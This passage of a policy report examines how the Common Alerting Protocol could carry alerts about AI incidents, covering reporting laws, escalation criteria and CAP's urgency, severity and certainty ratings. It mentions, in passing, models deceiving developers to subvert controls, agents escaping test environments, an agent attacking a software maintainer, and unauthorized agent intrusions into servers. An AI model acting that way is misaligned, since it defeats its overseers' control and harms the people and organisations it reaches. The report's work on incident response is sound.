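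An alert can identify a place by an administrative code instead of drawing its outline, which keeps the message short. But the receiver then needs a map of the coded areas, and some authorities do not publish one. Without it, an app cannot determine whether its user is inside the alert area. Gutbrod noted that these codes and very complex outlines also slow down processing.

Errors in identifiers and event codes can do more damage, because software may act on them without anyone noticing. During the workshop, Krause discovered that one feed was reusing identifiers that should have been permanently unique. He also describes an error in the Event Terms List, an optional OASIS list of event names and codes. A draft and a later version gave the same codes different meanings, but both used the same label in CAP messages. A receiver therefore could not tell a dust storm from a drug supply problem,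 or snowfall from falling space debris. Krause concluded that the existing codes were practically useless until OASIS fixed this, and said that a solution was in progress.

The same mix-up could happen with codes for AI incidents. If two agencies used different versions of a list, the code for "model weights stolen" in one could mean "service outage" in the other. A version number inside every code would prevent this, and a plain-language event name would let people spot an error.

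A good CAP message can still go wrong after it is sent. Systems that convert CAP for cell broadcast have to shorten messages and fill in missing information, and Christian's 2024 report notes that different systems do this in different ways. During the California wildfires of January 2025, erroneous evacuation alerts reached 10 million people across Los Angeles County. Soraya Sutherlin, who leads Alert SouthBay, told the 2025 workshop that mobile masts had failed, messages had queued up, and some had gone out up to two weeks late. An expiry time prevents late delivery only if the last system to handle the message checks it.

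Giorgi Grigolashvili, an emergency management expert from Georgia, told the same workshop that CAP systems in developing countries depend heavily on donors and suffer when funding stops. CREWS and the Norwegian Refugee Council's expert roster, NORCAP, supported the software that brought CAP alerting to 19 African countries by the end of 2024. WMO reports that African users of its free CAP Composer tool issued 456 alerts that year, up from 22 in 2023. But WMO is now short of money too, and Health Policy Watch's *WMO Calls for Countries to Ramp Up Early Warning Systems* reported that it was cutting staff while urging countries to do more.

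### What an AI incident alert could inherit

The strongest evidence that CAP can work for AI incidents comes from its uses outside weather. FR-Alert, the French public system, has operated since June 2022 and covers technological, health and security threats as well as natural ones. The joint climate and health office of WMO and the World Health Organization is working on CAP alerts about extreme heat for healthcare workers. Such alerts are closer to an AI incident alert than a siren is, because they go to a professional group that must take specific action.

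Christian's 2025 report gives two more examples from Italy. After an accident at a petrochemical site released hazardous substances, the country's environmental agencies used CAP to communicate with each other and monitor the situation. The National Fire Corps, which has 35,000 firefighters, has exchanged CAP messages with other emergency services for 14 years. The services send each other messages from the first emergency call until the incident closes.

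The Fire Corps network is the best existing model for AI incident alerts because it connects organizations that must act, rather than alerting the public. It also shows how much work users must do beyond adopting CAP. The Fire Corps needed agreements with regional authorities and is still negotiating some of them. It is now rebuilding the system to comply with national cybersecurity rules and to fix problems synchronizing events between provincial headquarters.

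Most existing CAP feeds would be unsuitable for AI incident alerts because they are public and aggregators copy them within seconds or minutes. An alert that named a vulnerable company or an unpatched flaw would reach attackers as quickly as defenders. The services that read these feeds, such as Google, broadcasters and phone networks, can reach the residents of a flooded town but have no reason to contact a hosting company's security team.

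National borders are another obstacle. Krause shows a map of a toxic smoke cloud whose alert area stops exactly at the border of a neighbouring state. Aggregators dislike this, but alerting authorities told him the law forbids them to issue alerts outside their jurisdiction. Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands are working on cross-border alerts. AI incidents would raise the problem far more often, because an agent can run on a server in one country and attack companies in ten others. An agency in the first country might have the best information but no right to alert the companies under attack.

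A government that wanted to issue AI incident alerts would still save time by using CAP. It could designate an agency that already handles cyberattacks as an alerting authority for AI incidents, and its emergency services could lend that agency free software and staff who know the format. A private AI developer could not do the same, because only the head of an official alerting authority can authorize people to publish with the CAP Editor. Either way, someone would have to build a closed channel and persuade the right companies to monitor it day and night.

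## Deciding whether an AI event calls for an alert

CAP sets no threshold for issuing an alert, so a duty officer must decide that one is due before opening the CAP Editor. That decision needs a basis in law or in criteria agreed beforehand. For AI incidents, the closest available are the new reporting laws and a few proposals from researchers. Both help, but they were written for oversight and diplomacy rather than urgent messages.

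### Who must report what, and how fast

The EU, California and New York all require AI companies to report certain incidents to an authority. Most of their deadlines are too long for an alert.

| Rule | Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents, such as deaths, serious harm to health or breaches of fundamental rights | The national market surveillance authority or, for some systems, the EU's AI Office | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
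| EU Code of Practice | Signatories whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk | Serious incidents | The AI Office | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, other periods for other harms |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Critical safety incidents | The Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | 15 days from discovery |
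| California, SB 53, imminent danger | The same developers | Critical safety incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Any appropriate authority, such as the police | 24 hours from discovery |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large AI developers | Safety incidents | State authorities | 72 hours |

The Code of Practice is voluntary, but a company that does not sign it must show by other means that it complies with the AI Act. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* points out that under the Code a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to file early. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

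China has gone further in treating AI incidents as emergencies. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 puts AI security incidents on the same monitoring list as earthquakes and infectious diseases. A Chinese standards committee, TC260, has issued guidelines that sort generative AI incidents into ten categories and four severity levels. If the United States and China set up a notification system, they will need a common trigger, but a Chinese severity level does not translate directly into an American threshold such as 50 deaths or injuries.

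### Article 73 and the 2026 Omnibus

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the AI Act that took effect in July 2026, postponed the rules that give Article 73 something to apply to, but not Article 73 itself.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the article's starting date. The final Omnibus text, published by the Council of the European Union (2026), changes the dates for Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which classify systems as high-risk and set out their providers' obligations. These sections now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by EU product safety law. The new timetable does not mention Article 73, which is in a different chapter. But Article 73 only covers high-risk systems, and until December 2027 no system falls under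 the classification rules. The likely result is a reporting duty that is in force and that almost nobody has to perform. This is an inference, since the text does not spell it out.

Many older systems may never come under the duty. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start will be covered only if their providers substantially modify them afterwards. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if they are not modified.

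The Omnibus also changed who receives some of the reports. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI Office will receive serious incident reports about high-risk systems that a company has built on its own general-purpose model, or that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. It must then promptly inform the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. The harm may be happening in another country, so an authority that needs to warn local hospitals or companies could be the last to find out.

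The postponement matters little for most events that would call for an AI incident alert. A coding agent that escapes from a test environment, for example, would not normally count as a high-risk system. Its developer's duties would come from the separate rules for general-purpose models, which the Omnibus did not delay. The Commission issued a reporting template for incidents with these models on 4 November 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, but had not yet published its final guidance on Article 73.

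Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) notes that the draft of that guidance names early warning for authorities as one purpose of the reports. The European Commission (2025) also wanted reports to let authorities take timely corrective measures. A report filed within the 15-day limit can give early warning of the next incident, but it will usually come too late for the current one.

### California's reports go to an emergency agency

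California hosted some of CAP's field trials in 2002 and 2003. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) names Cal OES, the state's emergency management agency, as the recipient of AI incident reports. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a portal where developers and members of the public can file reports confidentially. The agency must review developers' reports and may review those from the public. Of the authorities in the table, Cal OES looks the best placed to turn a report into an alert.

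However, SB 53 does not require it to do so. A report needs only four items: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. An officer who wanted to write a CAP message from a report would still have to find out who was in danger and what they should do. The law also lets Cal OES pass reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and state agencies, but it does not mention the companies at risk or foreign governments. Cal OES could perhaps send them a separate alert without the confidential details, but it would need to find authority for that elsewhere.

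The 24-hour rule is narrower than it looks. It applies only to a "critical safety incident", which the California Legislature defined as one of four things:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
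- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

Under the first three grounds, the developer has to warn an authority within a day only if harm has already occurred and somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Deception is the only ground on which this 24-hour rule can apply before any harm has occurred. The developer may also choose any appropriate authority, so a call to the local police could satisfy the rule while Cal OES waits up to 15 days for its own report.

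### Eight criteria and ten incidents

Reporting laws decide what a regulator hears about. Escalation criteria decide whether an incident should go further, for example to other governments. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, designed a set of such criteria and tried it out on ten incidents. They started with 27 candidate factors from AI regulation, incident databases and fields such as public health and finance, and reduced them to eight criteria, which an assessor works through in order:

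| Criterion | Question |
|---|---|
| 1. AI causation | Was AI a cause, and how confident is the assessor? |
| 2. Scope | Do existing rules exclude the field, as they often do for military uses? |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Did AI assist with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did model weights get out, or did the developer lose control? |
| 4. Pattern | Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? |
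| 5. Harm | Is there harm of a recognized kind, and is it severe or catastrophic (level 4 or 5)? |
| 6. Spread | Does containing it require international coordination? |
| 7. Irreversibility | Does permanent damage in one country affect others? |
| 8. Near miss | Did a narrow escape reveal a weakness that other systems or countries share? |

An event that meets criterion 3 is escalated directly, even if it has caused no harm, and so is one that causes severe harm across borders. A less severe incident that is relevant to other countries, or an informative near miss, is classed as an "alert", and everything else is discarded. Here "alert" is the middle of three outcomes and means that countries should share information or offer support. An incident that qualifies for it may not be urgent.

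Five of the ten incidents came out as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard". The last column below gives this report's own judgement of whether an urgent message could have helped.

| Incident | Result | Would an urgent alert have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese state-sponsored hackers use Claude Code for espionage against critical infrastructure | Escalate | Yes. Targets could have searched for intruders |
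| Grok users create sexualized deepfakes, including of minors | Escalate | Partly. Platforms could have blocked the images |
| The agent platform Moltbook exposes 1.5 million access tokens | Alert | Yes. Services could have revoked the tokens |
| Chatbot users suffer psychological harm | Escalate | No. There was no particular moment to act |
| An AI agent publicly attacks a software maintainer who rejected its code | Alert | Perhaps. Other maintainers could have watched for it |
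| Indian authorities disrupt an alleged ricin plot, with AI involvement unconfirmed | Discard | No. The authorities had already intervened |
| The Israeli military reportedly uses AI to identify targets | Discard | No. Civil authorities do not issue alerts on military operations |
| OpenAI allegedly does not tell authorities about violent chats by a user who later carries out a school shooting | Discard | Yes. Police could have intervened |
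| Russian military intelligence funds AI-generated fake news | Escalate | Little. The campaigns ran for a long time |
| A pro-Russian network seeds AI training data with disinformation | Escalate | Little. Developers could filter the sites, but hours hardly mattered |

Only one of the five escalated incidents clearly called for an urgent message. One of the three discarded incidents, the school shooting, also did. Gomez and colleagues discarded it because AI had not caused the shooting and was only a possible means of detecting it. That is reasonable for an international AI framework, but a duty officer who followed it strictly would not have called the police.

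The mismatch comes from how the criteria treat time. The researchers folded the speed at which an incident spreads into criterion 6 because, in their view, speed affects urgency but does not determine whether to escalate. Speed is close to decisive, however, in deciding whether to issue an alert. An alerting authority could borrow most of the eight criteria, but it would also have to ask whether anyone who receives the message can still reduce the harm.

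The test is also modest. The team chose the incidents, applied its own framework to them and judged the results, and it acknowledges that other assessors might decide differently. Two of the five escalations share an entry in the AI Incident Database, so they are not fully independent. The paper's explanation of severity is also hard to follow. It reports that the deepfakes and the psychological harm escalated because they were severe in aggregate, but also that neither reached level 4 in any single category of harm and that the framework cannot add categories.

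### Four ways to miss an incident

Gomez and colleagues argue that current rules share four design patterns that make them miss incidents.

The first is waiting for confirmed harm. If someone steals a model's weights, the developer may see the theft but not what the thief does with them. By contrast, the World Health Organization's rules oblige countries to report a single case of smallpox. As enacted, SB 53 requires death or bodily injury before a theft of weights counts as a reportable incident. The paper gives the requirement as "death, bodily injury, or property damage," probably because it cites the state's Labor Code, where a separate definition for whistleblower protection includes property damage. The correction strengthens the paper's argument, because a theft that led to a billion-dollar fraud but injured nobody would not be reportable as a theft of weights, though it might qualify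 as a catastrophic risk that had materialized.

The second pattern is judging each incident alone. A single deepfake may look minor, but Grok's users produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour at the peak. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk refers to "a single incident" and has no provision for adding up related ones. The EU's digital resilience rules for finance (DORA) do require banks to combine incidents with the same root cause. An alerting authority would benefit from the same rule, since five companies that each notice a few odd logins may be seeing the same attack.

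The third pattern is thresholds that are hard to apply in practice. One of the AI Act's definitions requires an incident to have infringed "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights", which a developer cannot easily tell from its data. SB 53 has the opposite problem, because its thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, are clear but very high. These apply to only part of the law, and one injury is enough if it results from stolen weights or loss of control. DORA's thresholds lie in between and include 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours of disruption and effects in two EU countries. Even these would be awkward for an alert, because a team that waits 24 hours to see whether a disruption qualifies misses the period when a warning is most useful.

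The fourth pattern is treating every harm as a discrete event. This causes particular problems for alerts, as discussed at the end of this section.

### Notification within 24 hours

Alejandro Ortega of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, proposed a stricter rule in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025). Developers of the most capable AI systems would have to notify a government agency immediately, and no later than 24 hours after discovering an incident. The agency could then coordinate emergency containment. SB 53 has the same 24-hour limit, but Ortega's would apply to every incident his scheme covers, whether or not a life is at risk.

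Under his definition, an event can also be an incident without causing harm. Before releasing a system, the developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the system does not pose unacceptable risks. The developer might claim, for example, that the system cannot help a technical user who is not a security expert to find and exploit software flaws in a realistic setting. Any later event that weakens such a claim would be an incident. If such a user broke into a server with the system's help, the developer would have to notify the agency even if the user took nothing.

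This would catch many near misses that SB 53 does not cover. But the developer writes the claims, so a vague case would produce few incidents, while a detailed one might require the company to report every surprising test result. An agency that received dozens of such reports a week would still need criteria for choosing the few that deserve an alert. The proposal also covers only systems already released to the public, so it would probably exclude the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during an evaluation.

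A reporting deadline that runs from discovery does not shorten the time it takes to discover an incident. In 2026, an incident involving OpenAI and the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, took twelve weeks to reach the Australian government. The portal was accessed on 18 June, OpenAI discovered this in August, and the company notified the government on 10 September. Discovery therefore took at least six weeks, and notification took at least ten more days. A rule requiring notification within 24 hours of discovery could have removed most of the second delay but none of the first. CAP would not have shortened either delay, because both came before an officer had anything to send, and writing and sending a CAP message takes only minutes.

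SB 53 might not have helped either. If nobody was injured, the access would probably not count as a critical safety incident unless the model had deceived its developer. Even if it did count, the developer would have had up to 15 days to report it to California officials. Gomez and colleagues call the underlying problem "detection asymmetry". Developers are usually the only ones who can see a hazard before it causes harm, and they have the least incentive to report it. The researchers argue that this justifies mandatory reporting, but a duty to report does not make a company look for incidents, so governments would also have to set standards for monitoring.

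### Suspected events and false alarms

How much evidence an authority needs before issuing an AI incident alert depends on what it is asking people to do. Most of its alerts will come too late if it waits for proof, but recipients will learn to ignore it if it passes on every suspicion.

A simple calculation shows why. Let *p* be the probability that the event is real, *B* the net benefit of an alert if it is, and *C* the cost of a false alarm. An alert is worth sending when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as:

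*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

Suppose an alert about a real intrusion would save the targeted companies $10 million (all figures here are invented). If the recommended response is only to search their logs, a false alarm might cost $100,000 in staff time, and the alert is worthwhile if the probability that the intrusion is real exceeds about 1%. If the recommended response is to disconnect their servers, at a cost of $5 million, the probability has to exceed about 33%.

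In practice *C* is larger than the immediate expense of acting, because each false alarm makes recipients less likely to act on the next one. The probability is also a guess in the first hour. For both reasons, it is better to start with a request that costs little to follow. An authority could first ask companies to check for a particular sign of intrusion. If several find it, the authority could send an update asking companies to disconnect. It can give the first message a low certainty rating, and send a Cancel if the suspicion proves wrong.

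An authority should be more cautious about sending alerts based on suspicion when the audience is large. Twenty security teams can cope with a false alarm a month, but the public probably cannot. A false public accusation would also harm the AI company it named, so a first alert could describe the attack without naming the suspected model.

An alert should not require proof that AI is responsible. Gomez and colleagues' framework first tests whether AI caused the event, and the alleged ricin plot did not pass that test. This makes sense for international AI policy, but a company with an intruder on its network has to fix the same vulnerability whether the intruder is a person or a model. The researchers left out intent, partly because assessors can rarely determine it so early, and AI involvement can be just as hard to establish. AI involvement matters in the first hour only if it changes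 the advice, for instance because the quickest way to stop the attack is to ask a developer to shut down its agents.

### Continuing harms

Some of the most widespread harms from AI have no clear beginning. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Anthropic analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found severe potential for what it calls disempowerment in fewer than one in 1,000, though the share rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Gomez and colleagues call such harms "standing conditions". Counting them as incidents would mean that the criteria for international spread are always met, which would make escalation meaningless, but excluding them would leave hundreds of thousands of people outside the framework.

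CAP is also a poor fit for these harms. An officer could not give a meaningful onset time, and any expiry time would be arbitrary. The officer would have to keep renewing the message and might never be able to send an AllClear. Most of what a recipient could do in the next hour would be just as useful next month. A regular report to a health regulator, followed by changes to the product, would do more good than an alert.

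An abrupt rise in a continuing harm can justify an alert. Banks expect some fraud every day and raise the alarm when losses exceed a set tolerance. For AI, Gomez and colleagues likewise propose agreeing on categories of harm, monitoring them continuously, and escalating when the rate jumps or stays above its usual level. If signs of suicidal thinking among a chatbot's users doubled in the two days after an update, an alert would be justified. The event would have a start, a probable cause and people who could act on it, since the developer could withdraw the update and crisis lines could bring in more staff.

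Nobody can set such tolerances yet, because OpenAI and Anthropic measure overlapping but different things and have published one-off studies rather than continuous figures. Without shared definitions, an apparent jump at one company might only reflect a change in how it counts.

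## Rating urgency, severity and certainty for an AI event

An officer who has decided to send an alert must rate its urgency, severity and certainty, because a CAP info block is invalid without all three ratings. OASIS gives each scale five values:

| Urgency | Severity | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate: people should act at once | Extreme: extraordinary threat to life or property | Observed: the event has happened or is happening |
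| Expected: people should act within the next hour | Severe: significant threat to life or property | Likely: probability above about 50% |
| Future: people should act in the near future | Moderate: possible threat to life or property | Possible: probability of about 50% or less |
| Past: nobody needs to act any more | Minor: minimal or no known threat | Unlikely: probability of about zero |
| Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

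An officer who knows very little can rate urgency, severity and certainty all as Unknown and still send a valid message. OASIS intends the three ratings together to distinguish more emphatic messages from less emphatic ones, but provides no formula for combining them. Recipients may disagree about whether a moderate threat that is certain matters more than an extreme threat that is only possible.

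### What each scale measures

Urgency describes when people should act, not when the event happens. "Expected" means they should act within the next hour, though it sounds like a forecast. This matters for AI incidents because they are often discovered late. If a company learns today that an agent stole its customers' passwords last week, the theft is over, but the customers should change their passwords now. The right rating is Immediate. Past applies only when nobody has anything left to do. The scale doesn't distinguish between actions due after the first hour, so a request to search server logs by this evening and a request to install a repair by Friday are both Future.

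Severity rates threats to life or property using terms such as "extraordinary" and "significant", which OASIS does not define numerically. Deaths, damaged equipment and stolen money fit easily, but many AI harms do not. Leaked medical records can do a person serious harm without threatening life or property in the ordinary sense. An officer could stretch "property" to include data, choose Minor and understate the harm, or choose Unknown and give the impression that nobody has assessed it. In each case, the description has to explain the harm.

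The severity scale also mixes size with probability. Extreme and Severe describe how big the threat is, but Moderate means a "possible" threat. An officer who thinks a catastrophe improbable might count that doubt twice, by choosing Moderate for severity and Possible for certainty. Recipients would then think the alert was about a middling event that may not happen, when the officer meant a catastrophe. It is safer to rate severity as if the event were going to happen and express all the doubt in the certainty rating.

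Certainty is the only one of the three scales with probabilities, but Possible covers everything from about 50% down to almost zero, so a 45% risk and a 2% risk get the same rating. CAP 1.0 also had a value called Very Likely, which receivers should now treat as Likely. WMO's training sheet puts a probability of exactly 50% under Likely, while the OASIS standard puts it under Possible. Nobody can distinguish 50% from 51% in the first hour of an incident, but "fifty-fifty" is a common estimate, and two officers who trained with different documents could rate it differently.

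### Four AI events on the three scales

The ratings below are this report's own illustration, for four invented events.

| Event | Urgency | Severity | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief has copied a model's weights to a rented server, where the hosting company could still find them | Expected | Severe | Observed |
| An AI agent is logging in to hospital servers without authorization | Immediate | Severe | Observed |
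| A user who got AI help towards a biological weapon is preparing an attack | Immediate | Extreme | Possible |
| After an update, a model that many pharmacies use is recommending wrong doses | Immediate | Severe | Likely |

After a theft of model weights, the correct urgency rating can fall even as the danger grows. While only one copy exists, a hosting company can delete it. If the thief publishes the files, thousands of copies may exist, and nobody can do much about them within the hour. The correct rating then drops to Future, because people should still prepare for misuse. A recipient who equates urgency with seriousness would think the situation had improved. Severity is also hard to judge. The weights are valuable property, so the theft alone may justify Severe, but the threat to life depends on what the model can do and whether the thief can remove its safeguards.

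The agent in the hospital servers fits CAP best because it resembles an ordinary intrusion. The logs show the logins, and the hospital can block the account. It is harder to establish that the agent acted without authorization. A security firm may have supplied it to test the hospital's defences, or an employee may have given it instructions broad enough to cover what it did. The logins are therefore Observed, but the lack of authorization is only Likely. Severity should reflect what the agent can reach, since access to some data, such as medication records, threatens patients.

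CAP's ratings fit worst when an AI has helped someone work towards a weapon. The developer has a record of the conversation, but the chance that an attack will follow may be only a few percent. "Possible" is the correct certainty rating, but the police can't tell from it whether the officer issuing the alert means 2% or 40%. Urgency also differs by recipient. The police may need to act immediately, while hospitals that could stock up on treatments have longer.

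A failure in a widely used model can be more severe for some users than for others. Wrong answers could endanger a pharmacy's patients, while an advertising agency might lose only an afternoon's work. A single severity rating would be too high for the agency or too low for the pharmacy, so each group should have its own info block. Certainty depends on how the model fails. Everybody notices an outage, but a model that keeps giving wrong answers may go undetected until a few pharmacists complain. The officer then has to decide whether those complaints make a faulty update likely.

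Three of the four events have an urgency of Immediate and the other is Expected. Most AI incident alerts would probably have one of these two ratings at first, because an event that can wait until next week should go in a report instead of an alert. Recipients with several alerts would therefore have to rely mainly on severity and certainty to decide which to handle first.

### One field for three uncertainties

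In the first hour of an AI incident, an officer may be unsure whether the event happened, whether AI caused it and whether harm will follow, but CAP has only one certainty field for all three doubts.

Suppose a power company reports odd logins. Analysts put the chance of a real break-in at 90%. If there is an intruder, they think there is a 60% chance that it is an AI agent. They also think that a real break-in has a 20% chance of leading to a power cut, whoever is behind it. The certainty rating then depends on how much the officer includes in the name of the event:

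| Event named in the alert | Calculation | Probability | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at a power company | 0.9 | 90% | Likely |
| Break-in by an AI agent | 0.9 × 0.6 | 54% | Likely |
| Power cut after a break-in | 0.9 × 0.2 | 18% | Possible |
| Power cut after a break-in by an AI agent | 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.2 | 11% | Possible |

If the analysts put the chance of AI involvement at 50% instead of 60%, the probability of a break-in by an AI agent falls to 45%, and its certainty rating changes from Likely to Possible. The break-in is just as certain as before, and the power company should still respond the same way. So the officer should leave AI out of the event's name unless AI involvement changes the advice, and explain the suspicion in the description.

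The notification system that the United States and China discussed in 2026 would be an exception. A government that warns another about a cyberattack from its own territory may mainly want to say that an autonomous system did it and no official ordered it. The event should then be something like "intrusion by an autonomous AI system", and the certainty rating should cover both the intrusion and its cause. If the sender is 95% sure of the intrusion and 40% sure that an AI system acted alone, the combined probability is 38%, which is Possible. The sender would have to explain in the description that the doubt is about the cause, or the other government might think the intrusion itself was uncertain.

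An officer should also revise the certainty rating as reports come in. In one of OASIS's scenarios, tsunami sirens along a beach share their sensor readings, and each siren sounds only when the combined readings indicate a threat. An agency could combine companies' reports of suspicious logins in a similar way. Suppose it initially puts the probability that a coordinated attack is under way at 10%, and each report is four times as probable if the attack is real as if it is not. The first report raises the probability to 31%, which is still Possible, and the second raises it to 64%, which is Likely.

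This works only if the reports are independent. Two companies that use the same faulty detection software have in effect sent one report. The agency also needs to know how strong each company's evidence is, which a rating of Possible does not show.

### The theft or the attack

The sender also chooses which stage of an incident to name. OASIS defines all three ratings as ratings of the alert's "subject event", but leaves the sender to decide what that event is. A theft of model weights can produce two quite different alerts:

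| Event named in the alert | Urgency | Severity | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of model weights | Expected | Severe | Observed |
| Cyberattacks with the stolen model | Future | Extreme | Possible |

Both rows are accurate, but an officer who combines them, taking Extreme from the feared attacks and Observed from the theft, produces an alert that looks like a catastrophe in progress. A program that disconnects a company's systems whenever it receives this combination would do so even though no attack had happened. OASIS's wording does not clearly rule out the combination, because severity is a rating of the threat, and a theft can pose an extraordinary threat long before anyone is hurt.

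The same choice arises with natural hazards. After the Alaskan earthquake of January 2013, the tsunami centre could have named the earthquake, which had certainly happened. Its 09:30 update named the tsunami and rated it Likely, which was more useful because people on the coast had to protect themselves against the wave. Naming the event that recipients have to act on also works for AI incidents, but that event can differ between recipients. Hosting companies need an alert about the theft so they can look for the stolen files, while banks that the thief might attack later need one about the attacks.

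The subcommittee in charge of CAP has discussed separating the event from the alert in the format itself. OASIS's issue list of May 2015 mentions several competing proposals, including a switch that marks whether an info block describes the event or the alert. Much of the discussion concerned areas, since the place where an event happens can differ from where people should act. The subcommittee wanted more information from implementers and left the matter for CAP 2.0. In version 1.2, the sender still has to make the distinction in words.

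### The US threshold for phone alerts

In the United States, the ratings decide whether most emergency alerts can reach mobile phones. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates communications, sets the conditions for Wireless Emergency Alerts, the messages that participating operators send to every compatible phone in an area. In CustomsMobile's *Classification*, a copy of the rule checked in February 2026, an Imminent Threat Alert must meet all of these conditions:

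- urgency is Immediate or Expected
- severity is Extreme or Severe
- certainty is Observed or Likely

Urgency, severity and certainty each have five possible ratings, which gives 125 combinations. Only 8 of them pass, because an alert must have one of the top two ratings on all three scales.

The threshold has been stable for years and appears to be still in force. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Classification* (2012) already required a minimum value for each of the three ratings, and FindLaw's copy, current to January 2025, has the same conditions as today's version. The final rules in the FCC's *Modernization of the Nation's Alerting Systems* (2026), adopted in June, change only the part on radio and television alerts. The document's proposals for phones cover matters such as duplicate messages, geographic targeting and the retirement of 90-character texts, and do not change the ratings.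 Comments closed on 31 August and replies were due by 29 September, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Communications Commission closes consultation on Wireless Emergency Alerts* (2026).

Of the four AI events above, only the planned biological attack fails the threshold, although it is the only one with a severity of Extreme. The threshold does not test whether an alert would help, so the stolen weights pass even though hardly anyone who received the message on their phone could do anything about them. Passing does not oblige anybody to send an alert. According to a training page by FEMA, the federal emergency management agency, local administrators decide which event codes qualify.

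Phone users may never learn the ratings. According to CustomsMobile, a phone alert must include the type of event, the area, the recommended action, the expiry time and the sending agency, but it does not have to include the urgency, severity or certainty. If an event has a 55% probability, people who receive the alert will probably take it as a fact unless the sender explains the doubt in the text, which is limited to 360 characters.

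### Alerts exempt from the threshold

The threshold applies only to Imminent Threat Alerts. Three other classes have their own conditions.

A National Alert can come from the President, a person the President has designated or the head of FEMA. Operators must transmit it on receipt and ahead of all other alerts, and the FCC notes that it is the only class people cannot turn off. Because the rule sets no minimum ratings for it, a National Alert could warn of an AI event with a low probability and extreme consequences, but only if one of those people decided to send it.

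AMBER Alerts, which are issued for abducted children, use five criteria instead of ratings. The police must have confirmed the abduction and entered the child's details in a national database, the child must be 17 or younger, and the police must believe that the child is in imminent danger. There must also be enough information about the child and the abduction to believe that an immediate broadcast will help. These criteria handle uncertainty better than CAP's certainty field because they require confirmation of the event but only a belief about the harm. They also include a test of usefulness, which the Imminent Threat threshold lacks. Criteria for AI incidents could likewise require, for example, proof that a model's weights have left the developer's network and a reasonable belief that recipients can still limit the damage.

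A Public Safety Message recommends actions that are likely to save lives or protect property. It does not have to meet the minimum ratings itself, but an authority can issue it only in connection with an alert of another class, so it cannot serve as a milder first warning. For example, if an AI failure contaminated a town's water and authorities issued an Imminent Threat Alert against drinking it, they could use a Public Safety Message to tell people where to collect bottled water.

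FEMA's training page lists the three minimum ratings as requirements for sending a phone alert, without mentioning the rule's exemptions. An officer who learned the rules from that page might decide not to send an exempt message, or might inflate its ratings.

*CAP v1.1 IPAWS Public Review Profile*, an early draft of federal rules for CAP messages, shows how computers could recognize the exempt classes. The gateway to the phone operators would treat the event code "EAN" as a presidential alert and "CAE" as a child abduction. The draft also used ratings to keep radio and television tests off phones. Stations would air a test only if its status was Actual, so the sender had to rate its urgency and certainty Unknown and its severity Minor.

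Public Safety Canada describes a "Broadcast Immediate" list of event types, each with conditions for urgency, severity and certainty. Emergency management officials add a type of event if it involves an imminent or unexpected threat to life, and broadcasters then present alerts about it as soon as possible, even if this interrupts a programme. An AI event would have to match a type on the list, so a sender could not get an alert about it on air merely by choosing high ratings. The drawback is that somebody has to foresee a type of event for it to be listed.

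### A 5% chance of 100,000 deaths

Under the American threshold, high severity cannot make up for low certainty, so the threshold can block the alert about the greater danger. In one hypothetical case, an agency believes there is a 5% chance that attackers with AI help are about to release a pathogen that would kill 100,000 people. In another, it believes there is a 60% chance that a faulty AI controller will cause a leak at a chemical plant and kill ten.

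| | Pathogen | Chemical leak |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 5% | 60% |
| Deaths if it happens | 100,000 | 10 |
| Expected deaths (probability × deaths) | 5,000 | 6 |
| Urgency | Immediate | Immediate |
| Severity | Extreme | Severe |
| Certainty | Possible | Likely |
| Meets the phone threshold | No | Yes |

The pathogen has more than 800 times as many expected deaths, but the phone operators would receive only the alert about the leak.

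By the previous section's test, the probability has to exceed *C* / (*B* + *C*), where *B* is the benefit of a correct alert and *C* is the harm from a false alarm. A fixed cut-off of 50% is therefore right only if *B* equals *C*. Suppose an alert would save one in ten of the victims, which is 10,000 people for the pathogen and one for the leak. At a probability of 5%, the pathogen alert is worthwhile unless a false alarm would do as much harm as 526 deaths, for example by causing a dangerous panic. At 60%, the leak alert is worthwhile unless a false alarm would do as much harm as 1.5 deaths.

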